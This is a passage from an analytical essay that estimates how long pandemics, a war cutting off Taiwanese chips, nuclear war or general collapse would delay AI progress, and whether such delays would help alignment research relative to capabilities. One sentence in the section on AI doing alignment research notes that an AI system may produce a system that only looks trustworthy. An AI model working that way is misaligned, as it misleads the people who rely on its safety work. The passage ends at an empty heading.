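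Scientists' working hours had mostly recovered by January 2021, but they had started far fewer new projects. In *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) ran a similar survey that month and found total hours 4% below normal, compared with 14% in April 2020. The roughly two-thirds of scientists who had done no COVID-19 research started 36% fewer projects in 2020 than in 2019, though their publications fell by only 9%. New projects fell by a similar amount in almost every field, so closed laboratories were probably not the main cause. Fewer chance meetings, extra teaching and uncertainty about the future could have affected mathematicians as much as chemists.

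Research on COVID-19 itself boomed. A tenth of the preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in 2020 were about the disease, according to Dimensions database figures reported in *How a torrent of covid science changed research publishing in seven charts* (Price, 2020). Scientists who worked on the disease reported almost no fall in output or new projects. Gao and colleagues found that the share of co-author pairs that were new rose by about 40% on papers about COVID-19 and fell by about 5% on other papers.

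The end of this boom does not fully explain the later fall in publications. *The long shadow of COVID-19* examined fourteen countries and found that publications still declined in 2022 and 2023 when it excluded the life sciences and biomedicine. Output kept growing in China and India, which is evidence against the idea that scientists had used up their unpublished work, unless growing research systems there hid the effect. Citations may have fallen as well. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) cites studies in which new collaborations initially attracted many citations, mainly for work on COVID-19, and then seemed to lose impact after the emergency.

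Dutch data show a much earlier fall. Radboud University's *COVID-19 hit Dutch scientists hard, but did not widen the gender gap* describes a 2025 study of more than 8,000 scientists. They published about a third less in 2020 and 2021, or 1.3 fewer papers per person each year, while world output was rising. Growth in the number of people publishing could raise the total even as the average scientist published less, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

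### Who lost most, and for how long

Scientists with small children lost the most research time. In the survey by Myers and colleagues, having a child under five was associated with a further 16% fall in research time, and being a woman with a further 4%. Studies disagree about whether women fell further behind men in publishing. *Author-level data confirm the widening gender gap in publishing rates during COVID-19* followed 431,207 authors in biology, chemistry and medicine, and found that women's output was 17% below men's in 2019 and 24% below in 2020. The Dutch study covered all subjects and found no such widening, but found that scientists with childcare duties or a migrant background lost more.

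*Academic Long Covid-19* (Derrick, 2026) surveyed 23,697 academic parents and found that most returned to their earlier parenting arrangements once lockdowns eased. The immediate cause of their lost time was therefore mostly gone, but projects they didn't start in 2020 could still be missing from their records years later.

The delay formula gives a rough estimate of the total loss. If research time was 24% below normal in April 2020, 7% below in January 2021 (assuming it recovered in proportion to total hours) and back to normal by the end of that year, scientists lost about two months of normal work. The estimate is three months based on the missing projects, since a 36% fall among two-thirds of scientists is about a quarter of a year's new projects, and eight months based on the Dutch publications. Yearly publication totals remained disturbed until at least 2023, but mostly because the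 timing of papers changed.

### Could complex industries survive much higher mortality?

None of these epidemics combined very high mortality with complex technology. A medieval village that lost half its ploughmen could still plough the better half of its land. Survivors could even become richer, because each had more land. Jedwab and colleagues use a formula for this effect, in which a fall in population from $L_0$ to $L_1$ changes income per person from $y_0$ to $y_1$:

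$$\frac{y_1}{y_0} = \left[(1-\phi) + \phi\left(\frac{L_0}{L_1}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

The share $\phi$ measures how much of production depends on land and natural resources, and $\sigma$ measures how easily labour and capital can replace them. With $\phi = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 2$, which are estimates for poor countries today, halving the population makes the survivors 26% richer. If $\phi$ is 0.05, as it might be in an industrial country, they become only 4% richer. The formula also treats workers as interchangeable, which is reasonable for farm labourers but not for people who make jet engines or vaccines.

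The case for an abrupt failure rests on this difference between workers. Suppose a product requires $n$ specialised steps, $k$ people in the world know how to do each one, and a pandemic kills a share $m$ of them at random. The chance that every step keeps at least one specialist is

$$(1 - m^k)^n$$

For a product with 1,000 steps, the results are:

| Specialists per step | 20% die | 40% die | 60% die |
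|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 10 | 99.99% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 96% |

With ten specialists per step, production would probably survive the death of 40% of them but almost certainly stop if 60% died. With five per step, 40% mortality would leave only about ten of the 1,000 steps without a specialist, but production would stop. At 1% mortality, even two specialists per step would give a 90% chance of keeping every step. The resilience of science and industry during COVID-19 is therefore weak evidence about how they would fare in a pandemic that kills 40% of people.

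The model may be too optimistic in some ways. One survivor may not be enough to run a factory, and deaths would not be random. If everyone who knows a particular step works in the same town, a severe local outbreak could kill them all. The medieval figures for Trento and Verona show how much mortality can differ between neighbouring towns. Fear could keep many more people at home than the disease killed. Losing even one supplier could stop a factory, as it nearly did at the Nagasaki steelworks.

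But there are good reasons to expect industries to do better than the model suggests. Retired workers could return, and engineers could learn a missing step from manuals or colleagues. With fewer customers, an industry could close most of its factories, gather the surviving specialists in one of them and use the others for spare parts. A factory with three months' supply of a component could also wait out a two-month absence, though stocks can't replace specialists who die. Medieval institutions also held up better than one might expect. England lost about half its people, but its government could still pass and enforce a law to hold down wages in 1349.

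Egypt is the closest medieval example of a complex system failing. Most farmers in western Europe relied on rain, so they could abandon poor land and farm the rest. Egyptian farmers relied on irrigation works that needed the same amount of maintenance even when fewer people used them. The historian Stuart Borsch argues that the plague left too few people to maintain these works. Floods then damaged the fields and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs harder. Real wages in Cairo fell between the mid-fourteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries, while English wages mostly rose. The case shows that a system can keep deteriorating after the deaths that weakened it. But the decline took decades and plague kept returning, so it isn't evidence of a sudden stop.

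A pandemic that killed 40% of the working population would therefore probably stop some of the most specialised industries, while one that killed 2% probably would not. How long they would stay stopped is harder to predict. Survivors could relearn ten missing steps at the same time, so the length would depend on the slowest one. That step might take months if it resembled making a new centrifuge, but could take more than a decade if it resembled rebuilding the cancer laboratory's collection of genetic strains. The United States supplied equipment after 1945, but a worldwide pandemic might leave no undamaged country to do the same.

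## How long a catastrophe would hold back AI

AI developers need chips, factories that make more chips, electricity, specialists, money, and stored knowledge such as papers, code and trained models. A catastrophe would damage some of these much more than others. For example, a pandemic could kill engineers but leave chips intact, and a war over Taiwan could stop most chip production without harming programmers in California. To estimate how long AI would take to recover, we can compare each input with the historical case it most resembles, then ask how much progress could continue with the inputs that survived.

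### How much of AI progress comes from chips

*Compute* is the processing power available to train and run AI systems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers also find better training methods, so they need less compute each year for the same result. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an older Epoch AI estimate that this algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), with a large uncertainty range of five to fourteen months.

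Multiplying the two factors gives growth of 14 times a year. Logarithms show how much of it comes from compute:

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5 + \ln 2.8} \approx 0.61$$

About 60% of the growth therefore comes from more compute and 40% from better algorithms. This gives a rough rule for $g$, the rate of progress in the delay formula:

$$g = 0.6\,c + 0.4\,a$$

Here $c$ is the growth of training compute and $a$ is the improvement of algorithms, each as a share of its normal pace. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms improved as usual, $g$ would be 0.4. Using the lowest and highest estimates of algorithmic progress, $g$ would be 0.27 and 0.51, respectively.

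The rule probably understates the harm from a chip shortage. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so $a$ would also fall if they had less compute for experiments.

### The chips already in service

At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 60% of all capacity is less than a year old. If the chip factories stopped, most chips would still have years of service left.

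Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) reports an unnamed Alphabet engineer's claim that heavily used chips last one to three years. In *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025), the data scientist David Bader puts the failure rate at about 9% a year. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has collected examples of chips lasting longer. Google has said that some of its AI chips still run at full load after eight years. Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. One person with an academic cluster reported losing fewer than 20% of its chips in six years.

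The shortest estimate is hard to reconcile with the fact that customers can still easily rent A100s. At Bader's failure rate, half of the chips would still work after about seven years. At the academic cluster's rate, half would last at least 18 years, but that figure extrapolates far beyond the six years of experience and doesn't account for chips failing faster when they are old.

Companies usually stop training on a chip well before it breaks. Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For chip designs since 2017, the median time from a chip's release to the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip loses its value when its electricity and cooling cost more than its work is worth. Both limits exist mainly because better chips keep coming out, so the old ones would stay in use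 if that stopped.

Developers could also train larger models on the chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train. An H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ a second. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 could have repeated Grok 4's training in about a day. A third of those chips running for a year could have trained a model with more than a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4, an increase that normally takes about three years.

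Training runs have probably grown faster than the stock of chips since then, so the reserve in late 2026 may be closer to two years. It will shrink further if leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips, as Epoch AI expects. Using the reserve would also mean taking chips from paying customers, but only a few owners would have to agree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

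### Where new chips come from

Most of the factories are on the other side of the Pacific. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the supply chain. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design the chips, and nearly all of them send their designs to one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC joins each processor to fast memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The most advanced plants also need machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

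The Chinese company Huawei has its own supply chain, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90%, while Insurance Journal (2026) puts it at 62%. The two sources probably define "most advanced" differently. The higher figure is probably closer for AI chips, because so much of the work goes through TSMC.

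TSMC is moving some production abroad, and Semafor reports that its first plant in Arizona is already making chips. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that TSMC would spend a total of $265 billion on twelve American facilities (*Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). According to Wccftech, TSMC's chief executive expects Arizona to have about 30% of the company's most advanced capacity once the site is complete. In February 2026, Taiwan called an American goal of moving 40% of chip capacity "impossible". A war in the late 2020s would therefore still cut off most of the supply.

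Suppose Taiwan stopped exporting and factories elsewhere could make a tenth of the usual number of AI chips. The chips added in a normal year equal 60% of the whole stock, so a tenth as many would add 6%, while failures would remove between 4% and 9%. The stock would barely change, and $c$ would fall to zero once developers had used up their reserve.

Chip plants in Taiwan could stop even if they weren't damaged. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Fortune (2023) that they need regular deliveries of spare parts, gases and chemicals from abroad. Without these deliveries, they would be like the German factories of 1946, which had most of their machines but no coal.

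### Restarting a plant and building a new one

Chip plants can recover from accidents within months. On 19 March 2021, a fire broke out at the chipmaker Renesas's factory in Naka, north of Tokyo. The company restarted production on 17 April at just under 10% of capacity and hoped to be back to normal by the end of May, according to Evertiq's *Renesas’ Naka fab to return to 100% by the end of May*. It reached full production on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, according to Evertiq's *Renesas is back to 100% after the fire*. If output rose at a constant rate after the restart, the plant lost about two months of production.

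An earthquake stopped the same factory on 16 March 2022, and Renesas (2022) reported full capacity ten days later. But SemiMedia reported that the factory's larger production line lost about three weeks of output, because the earthquake ruined unfinished chips. Making a chip takes weeks or months, so even a short stop can waste a lot of earlier work.

Both accidents happened in a country where suppliers and power companies were soon working normally. Renesas also makes simpler chips than TSMC, so a TSMC plant might take longer to repair.

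A new chip plant takes years to build. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, examined about 635 plants built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days. Plants took 584 days in Japan and 654 in Taiwan, but American plants of the 2010s took 918. These figures leave out permits and planning. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites estimates from the engineering company Exyte of about 19 months for Taiwan and 38 for the United States, where permits take much longer. A government could waive the permits in an emergency, but builders would still need chipmaking tools.

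Replacing an industry takes longer than building one plant. An online essay, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, cites an estimate that if Taiwan were lost, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites an estimate that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

VerWey's figures suggest a recovery time between 20 months and 15 years. Taiwan built 84 plants in the three decades he studied, while the whole world built about 21 a year. At that rate, replacing Taiwan's plants would take about four years if builders everywhere built nothing else. The most advanced plants would take longer, because ASML can make only a limited number of machines a year and the new plants would need experienced engineers. But 15 years seems too long if ASML and the memory makers survived. Twenty months is barely enough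 to build one plant, so it is plausible only if competitors could expand factories they already had.

Losing ASML itself would be much worse. Nobody else sells its machines, so they resemble the specialised laboratory equipment whose loss set scientists back for at least twenty years. Recovery could be faster than it was for those scientists, because a company has blueprints and many employees who know parts of the work, whereas a laboratory may depend on one person. But it could also be slower, because one of these machines fills 40 freight containers and contains parts from many other companies, which would also have to survive or be replaced.

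### Electricity, people, money and stored models

AI data centres need tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses when demand peaks. After a disaster, a large country with a badly damaged grid could probably still supply them if it put them ahead of homes and factories. Chip plants need steadier power. A grid failure in Texas in February 2021 closed three chipmakers' plants for several weeks, according to VerWey.

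The effects of losing specialists could last longest. AI companies might refill their posts faster than German university departments did after 1933, since they can hire from around the world and pay more than universities. Chipmaking is more vulnerable, because much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers' skills, and a small number of people hold some of the most important knowledge. For the rarest skills, one bad outbreak among the people who have them could matter more than the number of deaths worldwide.

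AI would also need more money than earlier sciences did. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that five large cloud companies would soon be spending more on equipment and buildings than their businesses brought in. They would then need loans or savings to keep building, so a financial crisis could stop construction even if no chips were damaged. Grants like the $500 that kept Russian scientists at work in 1993 could not replace this funding, because AI companies spend more than half of their money on compute.

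Stored knowledge is the easiest input to save. A trained model is a file of numbers, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with training it. Papers and published code already exist in thousands of places, but companies keep their best models private, so losing a few data centres might destroy every copy of some models. But saved files would not replace lost factories. Even having the design of the American atomic bomb probably saved the Soviet Union two years at most.

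| Input | Closest historical case | Recovery time | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | West German machinery, mostly intact but idle in 1945 | 5 years to the pre-war level of output | Workshops could keep machine tools going for decades, but AI chips are hard to repair |
| Chip production | Japanese particle accelerators after 1945 | 9 years to the old energy, 16 to a machine that could make pions | Part of the delay came from a ban, and Japan could learn from American laboratories |
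| Electricity | The Ruhr's coal mines, at about half of pre-war production in 1947 | Several years | Data centres need a small share of a large country's power |
| Specialists | German university departments after 1933 | Still weaker after 47 years | The figure compares departments with each other, and AI companies hire worldwide |
| Money | Russian research after 1991 | 61% of the 1989 level in 2019 | The Soviet state paid for almost everything, while AI has private and military backers |
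| Stored knowledge | Science divided by the First World War | Affected scientists still behind after 16 years | Journals had to cross borders by post, while anyone with a copy of a file can share it quickly |

### The case that war would speed AI up

Governments at war spend heavily on technology that might help them win. The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb in four years despite a famine, and parts of the United States that received more wartime research contracts produced more patents for decades afterward.

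*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, extends this argument to nuclear war. It predicts that most people would survive and keep most of their technology. The surviving powers would fear each other more, so they would have more reason to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for caution. The essay makes these points briefly at the end and gives no estimates, but the motive it describes is believable.

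Whether governments could act on it depends on the supply of chips. By the rule above, if a country's training compute stopped growing, its algorithms would have to improve two and a half times as fast as usual just to keep $g$ at 1. More money would help, but it could not quickly produce experienced researchers, who would also be short of compute for their experiments.

A government could take over civilian chips and use up the two-year reserve in one year. During that year $c$ would be 2 and $g$ would be 1.6. Once the reserve was gone, $c$ would drop to 0 and $g$ to 0.4. After two years, AI would be where it would have been in peacetime, and from then on it would fall behind. War could therefore bring forward a milestone that was less than two years away but delay a later one.

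Governments would also have to believe that more advanced AI could arrive in time to affect the war. In 1942, German officials kept their atomic bomb project small, partly because they did not expect it to produce a weapon soon enough. A government that expected a short war might assign its AI specialists to drones and code-breaking, as physicists in the 1940s left their own research to work on radar.

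The argument is strongest for a country whose chip supply survives the fighting, as American industry did between 1941 and 1945. Smaller wars may have little effect either way. In an April 2026 assessment of the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, though it could slow the building of data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

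### Five scenarios

The following estimates use a simple path for $g$. It falls to $g_0$, stays there for $h$ years, then climbs back to 1 in a straight line over $r$ years. The delay formula then becomes

$$D = (1-g_0)\left(h + \frac{r}{2}\right)$$

Each scenario has a shorter and a longer path. Nobody has measured how long these paths would take, so the values used here are assumptions that illustrate the calculation, based loosely on the historical cases.

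**A severe pandemic.** The disease is worse than the 1918 influenza but kills far fewer people than the Black Death did. On the shorter path, $g$ falls to 0.7 for a year, a somewhat larger drop than the 24% fall in scientists' research time in April 2020, and recovers over the next year. On the longer path, deaths and absences also stop some steps in chipmaking, so $g$ stays at 0.4 for two years and takes three more to recover.

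**A war that stops Taiwanese chip exports.** On the shorter path, developers draw on their reserve of chips while other manufacturers expand. This keeps $g$ at 0.6 for 20 months, after which it recovers over two years. On the longer path, Taiwan's plants are lost and developers fail to pool their chips. Compute stops growing and algorithms improve at three-quarters of their usual pace, so $g$ is 0.3. It stays there for four years, about the time needed to replace the plants at the world's usual rate of building, and then takes six years to recover.

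Other industries would compete for the remaining chips in this scenario. Industries that use chips directly account for 5.3% of the value of world production, according to Insurance Journal. AI companies might outbid many of them, since demand from AI was already raising memory prices for makers of phones and cars in 2025.

**A long conventional war between major powers.** The war lasts five years. On the shorter path, one side keeps its chip supply and spends more on AI, so $g$ rises to 1.2 until the war ends, then returns to 1. On the longer path, both sides lose most of their chip supply, so $g$ falls to 0.3 for five years and then takes ten more to recover, roughly as long as West Germany took to get from its prewar level of output back to its prewar trend.

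**If a nuclear exchange spares some industrial regions**, the delay depends largely on which ones survive, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, the factories that make them are in East Asia, and ASML is in Europe. A surviving region might have to make older designs, and Nvidia's best chip of 2016 did a seventeenth as much computation per dollar as the H100. On the shorter path, $g$ is 0.2 for three years and takes ten years to recover. On the longer path, AI research stops for ten years and takes thirty years to recover, twice as long as West Germany needed to return to trend with American help.

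**General collapse.** Governments, trade and universities break down almost everywhere. At Bader's failure rate, only 15% of today's chips would still work after 20 years, and survivors might need the electricity for other things. On the shorter path, progress stops for 20 years and recovery takes another 40. On the longer one, the halt and the recovery each last a century. No historical case supports either set of numbers, and the industry might never return.

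| Scenario | Shorter path of $g(t)$ | Longer path of $g(t)$ | Delay of a distant milestone | Delay of a milestone one normal year away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 0.7 for 1 year, 1-year climb | 0.4 for 2 years, 3-year climb | 0.5 to 2 years | 0.4 to 1.4 years |
| No Taiwanese chip exports | 0.6 for 20 months, 2-year climb | 0.3 for 4 years, 6-year climb | 1 to 5 years | 0.7 to 2.3 years |
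| Long conventional war | 1.2 for 5 years, then 1 | 0.3 for 5 years, 10-year climb | −1 to 7 years | −0.2 to 2.3 years |
| Nuclear exchange | 0.2 for 3 years, 10-year climb | 0 for 10 years, 30-year climb | 6 to 25 years | 3.5 to 17 years |
| General collapse | 0 for 20 years, 40-year climb | 0 for 100 years, 100-year climb | 40 to 150 years | 28 to 113 years |

A negative delay means that the milestone arrives earlier than it would have in peacetime.

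The last column matters because some important milestones may be close. On the longer Taiwan path, a milestone one normal year away would arrive 2.3 years late instead of five. This difference is small in a pandemic. In a collapse, the delay is long for every milestone because all work stops at once.

### What could lengthen or shorten the delays

The climbs may be too short, because they are based on West Germany and Japan, which had help from an undamaged United States. If a lack of such help doubled the climb on the longer path of the conventional war from ten years to twenty, the delay would grow from 7 years to 10.5.

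Catch-up growth could still happen in a damaged world. If one region kept its chip plants and others lost theirs, the others could recover by buying from it, as long as it was willing to sell. A government that treated AI as a weapon might refuse, and export controls already keep the best chips and chipmaking machines out of China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

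Surviving AI systems could speed up the recovery by writing software, planning repairs and teaching engineers the basics of unfamiliar jobs. After 1945, a factory that had lost its specialists had to find replacements or wait for new people to learn the work. Copies of an AI model could help every factory at once, if there were enough chips and electricity to run them. If this cut the ten-year climb in the same scenario by a third, it would save about a year.

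AI would probably help least with rebuilding chipmaking, where it most needs the help. Manufacturers keep many of their methods secret, so a model may never have learned them, and no model can make concrete set faster or produce a missing lens. Chips running models for the rebuilding also could not be used to train new ones, and a country short of food would probably put the rebuilding first.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that a pause might also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities if ideas and unused chips build up during it.

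## Whether the delay would help alignment

A delay would help alignment only if researchers got more alignment work done before advanced AI arrived. They might not, because a war that closed data centres and sent engineers to the army would also interrupt alignment research, possibly for longer than capabilities research.

### The alignment gain

Suppose that an AI system with some dangerous capability would normally arrive in $T$ years. A catastrophe costs capabilities research $D_C$ normal years of work, so the system arrives after $T + D_C$ years. The same catastrophe costs alignment research $D_A$ normal years. When the system arrives, alignment researchers have done $T + D_C - D_A$ normal years of work, compared with $T$ if nothing had happened. The difference is the *alignment gain*:

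$$G = D_C - D_A$$

If the catastrophe slows alignment and capabilities research equally, the delay does not help alignment, however long it lasts. After thirty years without any AI research, for example, the world would be no better prepared than before.

In the first section's example, progress stops for two years and recovers over six, so capabilities research loses five normal years of work. Suppose alignment research stops for only one year and returns to normal in a straight line over the next four. It loses $1 + 2 = 3$ normal years, so it gains two years relative to capabilities research. A system that was ten years away now arrives in fifteen, and alignment researchers have done twelve normal years of work by then instead of ten.

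The gain can also be negative. If alignment research stops for three years and then takes eight to recover, it loses $3 + 4 = 7$ normal years. The dangerous system still arrives five years late, but after only eight normal years of alignment work.

These sums assume that both fields have fully recovered before the system arrives. If they haven't, the gain is the difference between the two rates of progress, added up until the arrival date $T'$:

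$$G = \int_0^{T'} \bigl(g_A(t) - g_C(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

A system that was one normal year away would arrive after about 5.5 years. If alignment research recovers quickly, as in the example with the two-year gain, researchers will have done about 2.5 normal years of work by then instead of 1, a gain of 1.5. If it recovers slowly, they will have done 0.4, a loss of 0.6.

A field may also never fully regain its old pace, as happened to the German university departments that lost scientists in 1933. If alignment research recovered to only 80% of its normal rate while capabilities research recovered fully, alignment research would lose a fifth of a year's normal progress every year, which would erase a two-year gain in ten years.

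### Which field would recover first?

Capabilities research has richer backers than alignment research, because companies can sell what it produces and a government at war may want it for weapons. Alignment research relies on a small number of companies and donors, and a donor whose fortune is in technology shares could lose much of it in the crash that followed a war over Taiwan. The field also has few specialists, and a line of research that only five people understand may end if it loses three of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" even in normal times.

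Much alignment research needs access to the most advanced models, which belong to companies that might have more urgent uses for them after a disaster. Alignment research needs similar skills to other AI research, so an employer could easily move alignment researchers to other work.

On the other hand, alignment research needs much less equipment. Replacing Taiwan's chip plants might take four years or more, while an alignment theorist needs only a salary and a computer. Theoretical physics flourished in Japan after 1945 while experimental nuclear physics stalled, and grants of $500 kept many Russian scientists in research in the 1990s. Researchers who do need models could work for years on existing ones, as long as somebody kept copies and gave them access.

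Capabilities research relies on growing compute, while an alignment researcher testing an existing model mostly needs a steady amount. If chip production stopped, alignment experiments could therefore continue at roughly the previous year's scale while training runs stopped growing.

Whether the delay would help alignment therefore depends on the catastrophe. A cut in the supply of chips is the most likely to help. In the worse version of the Taiwan scenario, capabilities research loses about five years of normal progress. If alignment research ran at 80% of its normal rate during the worst four years and then recovered over six, it would lose 1.4 years, for a net gain of about 3.5. A pandemic harms people rather than chips, so it would probably slow both fields about equally, or slow alignment more because it has fewer people to spare. A long war in which governments pay for military AI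 is the most likely to set alignment back relative to capabilities.

### Alignment research by AI systems

This comparison changes if AI systems do much of the alignment research. Carlsmith expects their work to become important because human researchers would need a very long time to solve a hard version of the problem.

Some evidence in 2026 suggested that AI systems could do useful AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He has a commercial interest in these systems appearing capable, though he made the claim to argue for slowing down.

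His evidence is about building AI, which is easier to automate than aligning it. An AI system can measure whether it has made training cheaper. When it tries to make another system trustworthy, it may produce one that only looks trustworthy, and a person still has to tell the difference. But the two jobs share many tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, so it would be surprising if AI could speed up only one of them. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is more doubtful. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous".

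To the extent that AI does the work, alignment research depends on the same chips and models as capabilities research. Let $e$ be the share of alignment research that speeds up and slows down together with capabilities research. The rest is human work that loses $D_H$ normal years in the catastrophe. Then $D_A = e\,D_C + (1-e)\,D_H$, and the gain becomes

$$G = (1-e)(D_C - D_H)$$

With $D_C = 5$ and $D_H = 3$, the gain is two years if $e$ is zero, one year if it is 50%, and about five months if it is 80%. Even if the catastrophe didn't affect the human researchers at all, a five-year delay would gain only one year if $e$ were 80%.

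This may be too pessimistic. AI systems that do alignment research need chips to run on, but they don't need to be replaced by newly trained ones every year. If their owners set aside enough of the surviving chips, the systems could keep working while capabilities research waited. That decision would be political, since hospitals and armies might want the same chips.

If AI systems do most alignment research in the last months before a dangerous capability arrives, a few extra years of human work beforehand would be a small part of the total. Those years could still be valuable if people spent them learning how to tell whether those systems are safe to rely on. Carlsmith considers making automated researchers safe especially worth the effort.

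### Does the calendar matter by itself?

Under the formula, a year in which nobody works has no value. A rival view is that the whole delay counts, because some preparation takes time however many people work on it. New concepts often build on one another, so a second team can't start until the first has finished. Governments also need time to pass laws, negotiate treaties and train inspectors. Amodei similarly writes that more time for public deliberation about AI is surely good.

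But a delay helps only if people use the time. The mathematician Persi Diaconis stayed stuck on a problem for twenty years because he lacked the right contact, and a parliament that is rationing food will spend little time on AI law. The world could even end up less prepared, despite the extra years, if the catastrophe destroys the agencies and treaties that already exist.

A compromise is to let a share $v$ of a normal year's value come from the calendar and the rest from research. The gain is then

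$$G_v = D_C - (1-v)\,D_A$$

The table applies this to a catastrophe that costs capabilities research five normal years.

| What happens to alignment research | Normal years it loses | Gain if only research counts | Gain if research and calendar count equally | Gain if only the calendar counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It continues as normal | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stops for 1 year, recovers over 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
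| Stops for 2 years, recovers over 6 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Stops for 3 years, recovers over 8 | 7 | −2 | 1.5 | 5 |

In the last row, the gain is positive if calendar time accounts for more than two-sevenths of a year's value. Someone who gives calendar time even moderate weight will therefore see most delays as helpful. For someone who gives it no weight, whether a delay helps depends on what happened to the researchers.

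It seems reasonable to give calendar time some weight in a mild catastrophe. If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, legislatures in Washington and Brussels would still be working and could use the extra years. In a general collapse, calendar time should count for almost nothing.

### How much time alignment needs

Estimates of how much extra time would be enough range from about a year to decades. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted the time used to run AI companies more carefully and to work on alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). But he was asking for slower progress, and in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier,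 Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to align *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people), even with AI's help. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

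Carlsmith's view lies between the two. He thinks a delay of at least a few years, and possibly many more, would be worth having, and that the first years would be the most valuable. He doubts governments could maintain a halt for decades.

The people who propose the longest pauses don't expect today's researchers to solve alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in 2025 that humanity should use a halt to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to those enhanced people. Carlsmith, who discusses their proposal, expects any biological method to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop it and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. Copying human brains into computers might be quicker if AI helped, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

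An involuntary pause could plausibly provide the time Amodei asks for. In the example, a five-year delay, about as long as the loss of Taiwan's chips might cause, gains two years, which is enough by his standard. A catastrophe seems much less likely to provide the time that the longest proposals need. Only a nuclear exchange or a general collapse would delay AI by decades, and either would also wreck the biology laboratories and universities that were supposed to use the time.

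Even if alignment goes well, delay leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that superintelligence might remove. Carlsmith puts the background risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. He thinks a few years of delay would easily meet that threshold, but decades of delay might not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in an analysis Carlsmith summarises, counts only people alive now, includes their ordinary risk of dying, and favours a slowdown of at most a few years.

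An involuntary pause has to meet a higher standard, because people live through all of the delay but get only part of it as alignment research. Let $b$ be the yearly background risk and $r$ the reduction in AI risk from each extra normal year of alignment work. The delay is worthwhile, leaving aside the harm done by the catastrophe itself, if

$$r\,G > b\,D_C$$

With a five-year delay and a two-year gain, $r$ must be more than 2.5 times $b$. At Carlsmith's background risk, each normal year of alignment work would have to lower the risk by more than 0.25 percentage points. But a world recovering from a great war might be much more dangerous than today's. If $b$ rose to 1% a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 points.

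### The pauses of 2026

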